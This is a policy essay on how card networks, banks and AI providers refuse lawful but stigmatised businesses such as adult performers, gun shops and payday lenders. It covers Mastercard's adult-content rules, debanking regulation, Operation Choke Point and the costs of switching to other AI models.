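Mastercard followed with rules for every adult site. Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, announced them on 14 April 2021 as a way to keep illegal and unauthorized adult content off sites that take its cards. Verdeschi was a senior vice president at Mastercard. The rules took effect on 15 October and required acquirers to register adult sites and certify their controls. According to the ACLU and two processors that serve adult sites, CommerceGate and Segpay, each site had to:

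- verify people's ages and document the consent of everyone shown;
- review every upload before publishing it, and monitor livestreams as they happened;
- act within seven days on complaints and requests to take content down;
- let anyone shown in a video appeal for its removal, with a neutral mediator if the site refused;
- report to its acquirer every month;
- give Mastercard a login to inspect the site on request;
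- avoid marketing and search terms that gave the impression of child exploitation or nonconsensual activity.

Most of these rules would help someone in Fleites's position. A site that required identification and a consent form would have had a good chance of blocking a child's video, and a victim who found one later could hold the site to a deadline. US law already required producers of explicit material to keep age records, so a performer who films alone had little extra to prove. Visa later adopted very similar rules for sites where users upload adult content, according to Melon Farmers, a website about censorship.

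The rule about impressions is harder to defend, because it covers fiction. In the ACLU's example, a cinema could display a poster of a vampire seducing a young woman and still take Mastercard, but a pornography site that displayed the same poster might be breaking Mastercard's rules. Mastercard also didn't specify which country's or state's law decided whether content was illegal.

Some sites responded by deleting far more than abuse material. iWantClips, a site that sells fetish videos, told its performers that automated moderation was mistaking playing cards and kitchen knife blocks for weapons. The software also counted a performer's mirror reflection as a second person without identification. The standards applied only to material created or uploaded after 15 October 2021, but performers reported that sites removed older videos too. AVN Stars, a subscription site, stopped charging for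 content about two months after the standards took effect and then closed.

In August 2021, OnlyFans announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October, though it would still allow nudity. Performers protested, and it reversed the decision within a week. The ACLU treats the episode as a result of Mastercard's standards, and the timing is consistent with that. But Tim Stokely, then chief executive, blamed banks and said that OnlyFans already complied with Mastercard's rules. Stokely had reason not to offend Mastercard, but he had just as much reason not to offend the banks he named. Performers lost money even though the ban never took effect. One told a researcher that half her subscribers left after the announcement.

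### The ACLU's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 30 August 2023, the ACLU and a coalition of sex workers' and civil-liberties groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate the standards as an unfair business practice. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The ACLU counts performers as consumers because they pay transaction fees and the FTC has treated businesses as consumers before.

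The ACLU cites a survey of performers who lost content, accounts and income as evidence of injury. It argues that performers can't avoid the standards by changing sites because virtually every site accepts Mastercard. On benefits, it says that Mastercard had published no evidence that the standards reduced abuse. It also points out that Mastercard sells identity checks of the kind its own rules require.

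Whether adult sites can avoid Mastercard is open to question. The ACLU itself notes that American Express, with about 20 percent of the US market, doesn't process payments for adult sites. Mastercard's share was only slightly larger, so these sites already operate without one network of similar size. But a site that also dropped Mastercard would depend almost entirely on Visa, whose rules are now much the same. The ACLU's conclusion is stronger than its market-share argument, because performers need a network with different rules and there isn't a large one.

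The benefits of Mastercard's standards are hard to measure from outside because nobody can count the abusive videos that people decided not to upload. But sites have to report what they flag and remove, so Mastercard could publish totals without naming anyone. Until it does, neither side can show whether the standards prevent enough abuse to justify the lawful work they remove.

The complaint is weakest on causation. The ACLU concedes that it doesn't know whether Mastercard ever enforced the standards against a site, or whether sites acted only out of fear. It also says Pornhub began using facial recognition after Mastercard's announcement in April 2021, but the articles it cites on Pornhub's biometric checks date from February. Pornhub was probably reacting to the loss of card payments in December 2020. That would still be pressure from payment firms, but not from the policy the ACLU wanted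 the FTC to investigate.

The FTC normally keeps investigations confidential, so it is unclear what it did with the complaint. In March 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, applied the same unfairness test in letters to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. The letter to Visa (FTC, 2026) warned the company not to refuse customers over their political or religious views, and not to "countenance unlawful debanking" by banks in its network. Ferguson did not mention the ACLU's complaint or adult content, but he quoted an August 2025 presidential order that condemns refusing people service over their "lawful business activities", which would include the performer's. *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry* (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the letters a meaningful expansion of the government's stance, but its summary of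 the warning also refers only to political and religious views.

### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025, an Australian campaign group called Collective Shout urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for computer games, removed some adult titles. Its owner, Valve, said it had to comply with the rules of its payment processors and their banks and card networks. Itch.io, a smaller store that many independent developers use, hid all its adult games from search, saying it wanted to "prioritize our relationship with our payment partners", according to JikGuard's *Valve pushes back after Mastercard denies quashing adult content on game platforms*. It later began relisting some of the free adult games, which it had hidden along with the paid ones even though nobody needed a card to get them.

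Mastercard denied responsibility on 1 August in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content*, saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". Valve replied the same day in a statement published in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said that Mastercard had not spoken to it but had communicated with processors and acquiring banks. It said it had told the processors that its policy was to sell legal games, and that they rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

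Both accounts can be true. The processors knew about the rule and knew that acquirers would pay if Mastercard decided a game had broken it, so nobody at Mastercard needed to look at a game. But the claim to allow all lawful purchases doesn't match the rule, which prohibits brand-damaging transactions as well as illegal ones. Mastercard could drop the ban on brand-damaging transactions if it allowed every lawful purchase, and without that ban the processors would have had nothing to cite.

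PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* says Ferguson's warning about tolerating refusals by member banks fits the Steam case rather well. It adds that the letters may not help game developers, because Ferguson was enforcing an order that grew out of complaints by conservatives, and payment companies still have wide discretion in their business decisions. A developer could argue that an adult game expresses a political view, but most of the removed games would make poor test cases.

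### AI image sites

Payment firms have also restricted what people can make with AI. Civitai and Tensor.Art are sites where users share image models, including versions of open-weight models adapted to produce pornography or the likeness of a particular person. In 2025, both tightened their rules under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art said it was "temporarily" restricting models, tools and posts related to pornography or real celebrities.

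The restriction on celebrities protects people who never agreed to appear in the pictures, while the restriction on pornography also covers drawings of invented adults and pictures a performer wants to make of herself. A processor worried about its acquirer's reaction to the whole site has little reason to treat these cases differently.

Two years earlier, payment firms had made the opposite mistake. In 2023, 404 Media found that Stripe processed payments for Civitai and for Mage.Space, a site that let paying subscribers generate sexual images. Mage.Space's terms prohibited nonconsensual images, but reporters could find them by searching for a celebrity's name and a sex act. Stripe was refusing consenting performers while taking a fee from a site where people made sexual images of women without their consent. One likely reason is that Stripe's policy restricted businesses by type, and an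 AI image generator looked like a software company. A rule against sexual images of real people made without their consent would have applied to Mage.Space but not to consenting performers.

Mastercard has since moved some way toward such a rule. In the edition dated 2 June, Mastercard (2026) adds images "generated by artificial intelligence" to Rule 5.12.7 and lists unauthorized synthetic depictions of a real person among its examples of offensive material. Neither appears in the edition from a year earlier. Because the example covers only unauthorized depictions, the performer may still sell an AI-generated picture of herself if it complies with the rest of the rule. Whether she can do so in practice depends on whether her site and its processor are willing to check that she agreed.

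### Pressure from both sides in 2026

Mastercard continued to deny that it excludes lawful sellers. In May 2026, it reminded acquirers that vape products need authorization for sale in the United States, and said it would investigate merchants who sold products without it. After retailers' representatives complained, Hall (2026), Mastercard's general counsel, replied on 27 July that the company had not asked any acquirer to change its relationship with lawful sellers. She also wrote that Mastercard allows "lawful purchases", nearly repeating a sentence from the games dispute that had said "all lawful purchases". She announced a pause in penalties to give acquirers more time, but an acquirer that finds the authorization rules confusing can still avoid the risk of penalties by dropping small vape shops.

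Regulators and networks were meanwhile giving payment firms more reasons to be careful about whom they accept. Humboldt Merchant Services agreed to pay $12 million to settle FTC claims that it had processed payments for more than 1,000 merchants that defrauded their customers, according to Law360's *Humboldt To Pay FTC $12M Over 'Sham' Merchant Payment Biz*. It also accepted a permanent ban on serving merchants with a higher risk of fraud. PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026) counts two FTC cases in September that made it more important for processors to know about merchants, including their chargeback history, before approving them. Mastercard's new monitoring rules for scam merchants took full effect on 24 July. Acquirers must now investigate certain warning signs within 72 hours, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or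 condemn Mastercard?*. In July, a federal judge also ruled that Visa must face Fleites's claim that it knowingly profited from abuse material on Pornhub.

None of this requires a processor to refuse a performer with a clean record. But checking her record costs money every month, and the FTC's letters threaten action over customers refused for their politics or religion. A processor that turns away every adult business avoids that cost and faces little new legal risk from those letters.

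A seller who finds a processor still needs a bank account to receive the money. Banxta's *Business accounts for adult companies* (2026), a comparison by a company that matches businesses with account providers, examined the published rules of 138 providers in October 2026. It found that 58 excluded adult businesses and 9 accepted them with conditions, and it found no rule for 68. One of the nine is the Dutch bank Knab, which accepts self-employed sex workers aged 21 or over but refuses companies that develop software for the sex industry, which would include the maker of a caption-writing app for performers.

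## Bank account closures, fair-access rules and how far the comparison with AI holds

A bank debanks a customer when it closes their account or refuses to open one for reasons other than their own unlawful conduct or failure to pay. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, distinguishes governmental debanking, in which officials push banks to drop customers, from operational debanking, in which a bank acts for its own reasons. A refused customer usually can't tell which has happened. The distinction matters in any comparison with AI because a company that chose to refuse someone is more responsible for the refusal than one that gave in to its regulator.

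### How reputational risk entered bank supervision

Reputational risk is the expected loss to a company from being publicly associated with a customer. US bank supervisors began treating it as a formal category in the mid-1990s, when they put more weight on how well a bank managed its risks. In a 1995 letter to its examiners, the Federal Reserve listed it alongside credit, market, liquidity, operational and legal risk. The letter was about bad publicity, "whether true or not", over a bank's own practices. Supervisors and banks later applied the idea to a bank's customers as well.

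Worrying about a bank's reputation made sense because depositors who lose confidence can withdraw their money within hours, and a bank that can't pay them fails. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that reputational risk contributed to the collapses of Credit Suisse and of Signature Bank, whose clients included the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After First Republic Bank failed, the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation recommended doing more about this risk. But the depositors in those cases feared for their money, and a gun shop's payroll account gives depositors no such reason to leave a bank.

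Reputational risk is also hard to measure. An examiner can count the borrowers who have missed payments, but nobody knows what a bank would lose if a newspaper reported that it served a strip club. An examiner could therefore object to a lawful customer without showing that a loss was likely. The objection would stay private, because banks are not allowed to disclose what examiners tell them in confidence.

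### Operation Choke Point

In 2011, the FDIC published an article for banks about the risks of working with payment processors. It listed types of merchant that it associated with high-risk activity, including Ponzi schemes but also firearms, ammunition, tobacco, pornography and payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical payday loan fee of $15 per $100 for two weeks equals an annual rate of 390 percent. Some US states effectively ban these loans, and others license the lenders.

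The Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point in 2013. The department reasoned that fraudsters need a bank to take money out of their victims' accounts, so the government could stop them by pressuring banks. It sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment processors, relying on a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting an insured bank. One warning sign was a high return rate, the share of withdrawals that come back unpaid or disputed. Fraudsters have high return rates because their victims complain, but a licensed payday lender may also have one because its borrowers are short of money. In January 2014, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million over payments it had handled for a processor whose clients included online payday lenders.

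Some officials objected to payday lending itself. In emails that a congressional committee published in 2014, a senior FDIC official wrote that he couldn't stand payday lending and that it did not deserve any association with banking. A bank that heard this view from its supervisor had little reason to ask whether a particular lender was breaking the law. Several adult performers also reported in 2014 that Chase had closed their accounts, and some blamed Operation Choke Point. Pornography was on the FDIC's list of high-risk merchant categories, which makes their suspicion understandable but doesn't show that a regulator asked for the closures.

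The FDIC withdrew its list in July 2014. According to the University of Rochester, the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017, after criticism from Congress and lawsuits that accused regulators of intimidation. Payday lenders had complained that nobody ever passed a law against them. The government had acted through their banks, so the lenders couldn't contest the case.

### Fair-access rules

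A fair-access rule requires a service to judge lawful customers individually rather than exclude whole industries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, proposed one in November 2020 and finalized it on 14 January 2021, six days before the change of president. It would have covered banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Such a bank could have refused a customer only for failing "quantitative, impartial, risk-based standards" that the bank had set in advance. It could still have denied a loan to a gun retailer with too much debt, but only by using a numerical debt limit that it also applied to a shoe shop.

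Banks objected that the rule would make them lend in industries they did not understand, and that some real risks can't be quantified. The rule never took effect. Two weeks after completing it, the OCC paused its publication so that the next confirmed comptroller could review it. AEI, a conservative think tank, complained that this explanation would have applied to any unpublished rule from the outgoing administration, and suspected that the new administration preferred politicized lending.

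Several states passed their own laws. Since 2021, Texas has refused larger state contracts to companies that discriminate against firearms businesses. Florida went further in 2023, barring banks from refusing customers over their politics, religion or business sector unless they apply a quantitative, impartial and risk-based standard, and requiring banks to attest every year that they comply. Tennessee adopted a similar law for the largest institutions in 2024. On its wording, Florida's law could help an adult performer, since pornography is a business sector. The Texas law would not help her because it protects only firearms businesses, which the legislature favors.

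In March 2025, the OCC and the FDIC moved to stop using reputational risk in bank examinations, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In August, President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", which the FTC later quoted in its letter to Visa. Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review* explains that the order told regulators to find institutions whose policies had encouraged debanking over political beliefs, religious beliefs or lawful business activities. But the order's definition covers lawful activities only if a bank disfavors them "for political reasons", so a bank that turned away a performer out of prudishness, or because it expected chargebacks, could argue that its reasons weren't political.

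In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to write the change into their regulations. Under the proposal, neither agency could criticize a bank on the basis of reputational risk, or push it to close an account solely because the customer was in a lawful but politically disfavored business. These limits would apply only to the agencies, so a bank under no pressure from its examiner could still refuse such a customer for fear of bad publicity. In December 2026, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould asked Congress to consider a proposal on reputational risk in supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Gould Asks Congress to Consider Three Changes to U.S. Bank Oversight*.

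### What the OCC found at nine banks

The executive order led the OCC to review the nine largest national banks. Its preliminary findings, OCC (2025), list nine sectors that the banks had restricted between 2020 and 2023: adult entertainment, firearms, tobacco, payday lending, coal, Arctic oil, private prisons, political campaigns and digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Parts of some banks either strictly restricted certain services to sellers of "products and services of a sexual nature" or sent their applications to more senior staff.

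The banks' own words are the most useful part of the findings. One bank restricted activities that, "while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values." Another flagged sectors "with historically negative connotations", which is close to a definition of stigma. A third said that links to certain gun makers and retailers, especially those whose guns are associated with civilian violence, could create "franchise risk", the risk of damage to the value of the bank's business. It therefore served gun companies only if they followed what it considered best practice in selling guns. American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial sectors* reported that several banks cited franchise risk for pornographers too.

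The OCC announced its full report on 14 October 2026. According to the agency's release, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), it had by then reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 50,000 documents from the banks, totaling some 420,000 pages and including policies, procedures and decisions about individual customers. The OCC concluded that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine banks had policies that may have led them to refuse or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business activities.

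The release's examples of restricted sectors are oil and gas exploration, coal, firearms, detention facilities, tobacco and e-cigarettes, and digital assets. It names neither adult entertainment nor payday lending, although both were in the preliminary findings. The choice of examples suggests which industries the agency wanted the public to think about, but the list is introduced with "including", so the omission doesn't mean that the OCC changed its mind about the other two. *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026), another release from the agency, describes Gould discussing the report in Kentucky beside representatives of the local coal and firearms industries, and mentions no one from adult entertainment at the event.

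Gould called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had "denied, debanked and discriminated against" customers. The OCC summarized the report's main conclusion more cautiously, saying that the policies "may have" had this effect. The release also gives no count of refused customers. Gould did describe one refusal in Kentucky, where a bank would not help a firearms business go public because the business's policies on lawful gun sales did not meet the bank's standards. This example is better evidence than the number of documents, though helping a company go public is a very different service from providing a checking account.

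Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, had already called the preliminary findings a "nothing burger". According to Banking Dive, Levitin said the OCC had found only extra review of certain businesses, not refusals, and that the banks' conduct was entirely legal. The first point is partly right, since the OCC counted extra review as a restriction, which made its list look more dramatic. But some banks had also refused in advance to serve companies that earned more than a set share of their revenue from coal. Levitin's legal argument is stronger, since civil rights statutes don't generally protect a line of business. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) adds that experts saw political motives in the October report and considered reputational risk very real.

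The government has nevertheless continued to press the banks. *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking* (Ni, 2026) reports that by June 2026 federal prosecutors had subpoenaed banks for records and data on account closures. Thirteen years earlier, the Justice Department had begun subpoenaing banks about customers they had kept rather than dropped.

The president's family company, the Trump Organization, also sued Capital One in Florida in March 2025, alleging that the bank had closed more than 300 of its accounts in 2021 for political reasons. Capital One said it does not close accounts for such reasons. The closures followed the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, so any stigma came from that event and not from the company's business, which is mostly property and golf. Bank contracts normally let the bank end the relationship, so a customer challenging a closure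 needs some other legal basis, such as a state consumer-protection law. A gun dealer or an adult performer would face the same obstacle.

### The banks' reply

Banks' trade associations say that banks want as many customers as possible and that regulation stops them. ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, pointed out that the OCC's preliminary findings left out regulators' role in account closures.

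Banks cite the Bank Secrecy Act more than any other law. It requires them to watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and it bars them from telling the customer about a report. Suppose a strip club owner deposits large amounts of cash every Monday. The bank may file several reports, decide that monitoring the account costs more than it earns, and close it. The owner then gets a letter with no explanation and may well conclude that the bank disapproves of the business. Cannabis sellers are worse off, because Treasury guidance from 2014 tells banks to file reports on them even when they fully comply with state law.

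The Cato Institute accepts much of this. It proposes to end the confidentiality, take reputational risk out of regulation and reform the Bank Secrecy Act, which it says has turned banks into law enforcement investigators. If banks could explain why they close accounts, it would also be easier to catch the ones that use concerns about money laundering as an excuse.

The reply explains some closures much better than others. Of the nine sectors in the OCC's preliminary findings, digital assets is the only one for which the agency says banks often cited financial crime. One bank's staff wrote about protests and headlines in connection with coal, and at least two banks mentioned polarized public opinion in connection with guns. These reputational reasons appear in the banks' own documents, and no secrecy law required them.

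### Whether the refused firms found credit elsewhere

Operation Choke Point gave economists an unusual chance to see what happens when some suppliers drop an industry and others don't, because the Justice Department pressured only some banks. *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses bank supervisors' confidential data on individual loans to track what the pressured banks did and whether the affected firms then borrowed from other banks.

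The targeted banks reduced their lending and ended relationships, but most of the affected firms replaced all the lost credit at other banks on similar terms. The firms' performance and investment did not change overall. A firm that has just lost its bank might expect to pay more for credit, and Pablo Slutzky, one of the four researchers, told Smith Brain Trust (2024), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, that it was somewhat surprising to find firms borrowing the same amounts at the same interest rates.

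Sachdeva and colleagues (2023) described the firms' industries as "prone to fraud and money laundering", while the 2024 version of their paper calls the industries controversial and the firms likely to harm others. These are different reasons for cutting off a firm, and we can't tell from the study which, if any, applied in a particular case.

Both sides of the debanking dispute can use the result, which shows that a few banks can't shrink an industry on their own and that most of these firms came through unharmed. But the study is about loans, and its firms were established enough to have bank credit already. A performer who loses the checking account that receives her earnings has a more urgent problem than a lender who needs a new credit line. Some firms in the study also didn't replace their loans. According to the University of Rochester's summary, the researchers concluded that restrictions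 would have to be broad and coordinated to work.

### How AI providers compare with banks and card networks

| | Bank | Card network | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers in the US | More than 4,000 | Four large ones | A few leading companies, plus open-weight models |
| Public license and backing | Charter and deposit insurance | No charter of its own, but works through banks | No charter or deposit insurance |
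| Part in the product | Holds or lends money | Carries the payment | May write the text or run the chatbot |
| Switching | New account and new payment details | Possible only if buyers carry another card | Quick for a chat user, slower for a product built on an API |
| Explaining a refusal | Law forbids some explanations | Usually deals with the seller's bank, not the seller | Usually free to explain |

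**Number of suppliers.** A single AI provider's refusal is less harmful than a refusal by Visa or Mastercard, even though AI is closer to cards than to banking in its number of leading companies. A performer who sells subscriptions can't choose a card network alone, because her customers must carry its cards. But they don't care which AI model helped with a caption, so she needs only one provider to accept the work.

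The Choke Point study suggests counting only the suppliers willing to serve a customer. If a licensed casino wants a betting chatbot, OpenAI refuses but Anthropic's rules may allow it, much as payday lenders could still turn to banks that weren't targeted. Anthropic and Google prohibit explicit captions, and OpenAI's models should usually decline to write them, so the performer can be turned down by all three without any coordination among them. Her position is closer to the broad restriction that the researchers thought would work, except that she can still use open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw. Credit is also easier to replace than a model, because a dollar buys the same amount whichever bank lends it, while a second model may write worse captions.

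**Public license and backing.** In the OCC's December 2025 news release, Gould criticized the banks for how they had used their government-granted charter and market power. The argument is that because the public protects banks, it can ask for fair service in return. AI providers have no such bargain with the public, which favors their freedom to refuse customers. But the FTC warned the card networks about debanking even though they have no charter either, so the lack of one doesn't settle the matter.

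The same feature also leaves AI providers with one less excuse than banks for refusing customers. A bank can often say, sometimes truthfully, that it was worried about how its supervisor would react. No bank examiner rates Anthropic on its choice of customers, and Anthropic has no depositors who might withdraw their money if Claude writes a product page for a rifle. An AI provider may still face pressure from investors, legislators or payment partners, as OpenAI's list of payment-restricted products shows. But its refusals are more clearly its own decisions, and it should expect to defend them on their merits.

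The best reason for giving AI providers more discretion than banks is that a model can produce part of what a customer sells. When a model writes a porn performer's captions, its provider is more like a copywriter than like the bank that holds her earnings, and people generally accept that a copywriter may turn down pornography. But this reason depends on the task. When the performer asks for a filming schedule, the model contributes no more to her videos than her bank does, and perhaps less than a bank that lends her the money for a camera.

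The comparison therefore works best for customer-level refusals and gets weaker as the model does more of the work specific to the industry. If OpenAI refuses any advertisement from a gun shop, even one for hiking boots, that is very similar to a bank refusing the shop an account. Anthropic's ban on explicit writing applies to every customer, so it is more like a bank that offers nobody safe-deposit boxes than one that refuses them to pornographers.

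The case for a duty to serve is weaker for AI than for banking, at least while a business can still manage without a model, because losing an AI provider does less harm. A person who uses a chat app can open an account with a competitor in a few minutes. A company that has built a caption-writing app on one provider's API has to rewrite its instructions and test the new model's answers, which may take weeks, but it keeps its subscribers and its money. A performer who loses her bank account may miss her rent while she looks for another. A merchant on Mastercard's MATCH Pro list is still flagged when it applies to another acquirer, whereas AI providers have no publicly known equivalent for customers they have dropped. The case for a duty to serve AI customers could become stronger if businesses came to depend on models. For example, a small casino might need one to stay in business if its competitors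 used them to answer every customer immediately in 40 languages.

AI providers are already more open with customers than some banks were, because they publish their main rules. The OCC found that banks had nonpublic policies as well as public ones. A gun shop can read OpenAI's rule on weapons procurement before it spends money on a chatbot.

AI providers have less excuse for enforcing those rules without explanation. A bank that has reported a customer to the Treasury must keep the report secret. An AI provider has no such general duty, yet OpenAI says only that it "may" give a customer its reasons. A provider could reasonably keep the details of its classifier secret, since revealing them would help people evade it. But it could tell the gun shop which rule it applied and which messages it objected to, so that the shop could correct a mistake or change what it was doing.

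## What a refused business can use instead

If OpenAI refuses to support a licensed casino's betting chatbot, the casino can probably use Anthropic instead, but an adult performer who wants explicit captions gains nothing by switching between those two companies. She needs a closed model with looser rules, an open-weight model or a service built for adult work. How much a refusal harms her depends on the quality and price of these substitutes, and on whether their terms also forbid explicit captions.

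### Rival closed providers

The casino's main cost is the price of the new model. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, October 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. A casino that would have spent $1,000 a month on GPT-6.1 Sol would pay about $2,000 for the same traffic on Opus 5.5, unless a smaller Claude model could handle its gamblers' questions.

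For sexual content, the best-known permissive rival is xAI's Grok. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report that put "NSFW" (not safe for work) uses at "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Common Sense Media's tests, in which Grok's companion characters engaged in explicit roleplay, also suggest that the models can write what the performer wants. But a business can't assume it will be treated like an individual user, because SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) apply to individuals and refer developers and businesses to separate enterprise terms, which would govern a caption-writing app built on Grok.

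Grok may also become stricter. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). A company facing such lawsuits over images might restrict all sexual content, including captions. xAI had already tightened its image rules in January, so a performer who relies on Grok should have an alternative ready.

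### Open-weight models

An open-weight model would free the performer from later changes in a provider's rules. The strongest in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a business that avoids Chinese models would be roughly another three months behind.

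Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index. For cybersecurity tasks alone, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

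None of these numbers measures how well a model writes to a subscriber. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the ten tests in the firm's main index, which include scientific programming and very hard academic questions. The performer doesn't need a model with these skills to answer a subscriber who asks about her weekend. Kimi's results also vary widely, even among tests of this kind. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. On a hard academic exam taken without tools, it scored 39.4 against a closed model's 65.8.

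Chatbot Arena is closer to her task, because people there compare two anonymous answers and choose the one they prefer. Tunguz, an investor, writes that open and closed models were roughly level there for nearly a year after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 appeared, until new closed models moved ahead in 2026. But these voters judge answers to all sorts of questions, and few are choosing a message they would pay for.

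The gap hardly matters for simple work. Closed models could translate a casino's help page or answer questions about a gun shop's opening hours well before last summer, so an open model three months behind can do it too. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks like these. Open models may even be better for writing a performer's explicit captions if closed models refuse to do it.

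An open-weight model can still be poor at the subject the performer needs. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training before releasing the weights, and the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. A company could remove sexual writing in the same way. Users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, but teaching it a kind of writing that was rare in its training data takes more work. She would learn more from trying several models on ten of her own captions than from any index.

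### Specialist adult services

If she uses a specialist service designed for sexual requests, she doesn't have to choose or run a model herself. Few such companies could afford to train a leading model, so the writing is likely to be only as good as the open-weight model they have adapted. They also depend on payment firms, and pressure from those firms can quickly lead a site to ban what its customers came for, as happened at Civitai and Tensor.Art.

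A performer may need a specialist site less for pictures than for text. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that someone can adapt an image model to depict a particular person with as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, which some home computers have. A performer could do this with her own photographs. Civitai does not permit sexually explicit images of identifiable people, so she couldn't use the adapted model there, but she could run it at home.

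That rule had not kept abusers away. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total. They looked more closely at 2,000 of the models and found that 96 percent depicted women, with no sign that the women had agreed. Many had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use.

### One performer's monthly bill

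Suppose the performer has 250 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, which brings in $5,000 before fees. She asks a model for 3,000 drafts a month, mostly replies to subscribers, with some captions. Each request includes 2,000 tokens of instructions and recent conversation, and the model produces 500 tokens in response, including any reasoning she is billed for. Her monthly total is 6 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens.

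These amounts, the rental rates in the table, and the 120 hours of use (four hours a day) are assumptions. The token prices are the October list prices that Willison reported.

| Option | Calculation | Monthly cost | What she can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 × $2 + 1.5 × $10 | $27 | Non-explicit drafts, and corrections to explicit text she has written |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 × $4 + 1.5 × $20 | $54 | Non-explicit drafts |
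| Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's price | 6 × $2 + 1.5 × $10 | $27 | Explicit drafts only if the host and the model allow them |
| Small open-weight model on one rented processor | 120 hours × $0.50 | $60 | Explicit drafts if the model can write them, probably of lower quality |
| Kimi-sized model on 20 rented processors | 120 hours × 20 × $2.50 | $6,000 | The best open-weight quality, on machines she controls |

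Kimi might cost a little more than the table shows because it is wordy. In tests by Artificial Analysis, it generated 150 million tokens, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. If her drafts were longer by the same proportion, her bill would be about $38.

The last row is included because some open-weight models are too large to run at home. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, is 1.56 terabytes, according to an earlier post by Willison (2026). She would need 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it, and renting them would cost more than her whole income. She could afford to run a small model that fits on one processor, but Raschka's three-month gap doesn't apply to it. At an assumed 30 tokens a second, the small model would need about 14 hours to write all her drafts, so most of the $60 pays for keeping it ready for when a subscriber writes. If she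 already owns a gaming computer with a suitable processor, she pays only for electricity.

The quality of the drafts matters more to her than any of the affordable bills. If each of a weaker model's 3,000 monthly drafts needs 15 more seconds of editing, the editing takes an extra 12.5 hours a month. At $30 an hour, that time costs $375, several times the cost of the most expensive closed model in the table.

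### Licenses that forbid the same uses

Even a model that anyone can download may come with a list of forbidden uses. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model prohibits sexual solicitation, and a family of licenses called OpenRAIL forbids using a model to give medical advice, which could affect a dispensary whose chatbot recommends products for pain. The usual definition of open source, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes, rules out discrimination against "fields of endeavor", so a license that excluded whole trades would not meet it. But many downloadable models don't claim to meet that definition.

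Under Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models and has earned more than $20 million in any 12 months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. This wouldn't affect the performer directly, but it applies to most large hosts, so the companies best able to offer her the model cheaply need Moonshot's permission first.

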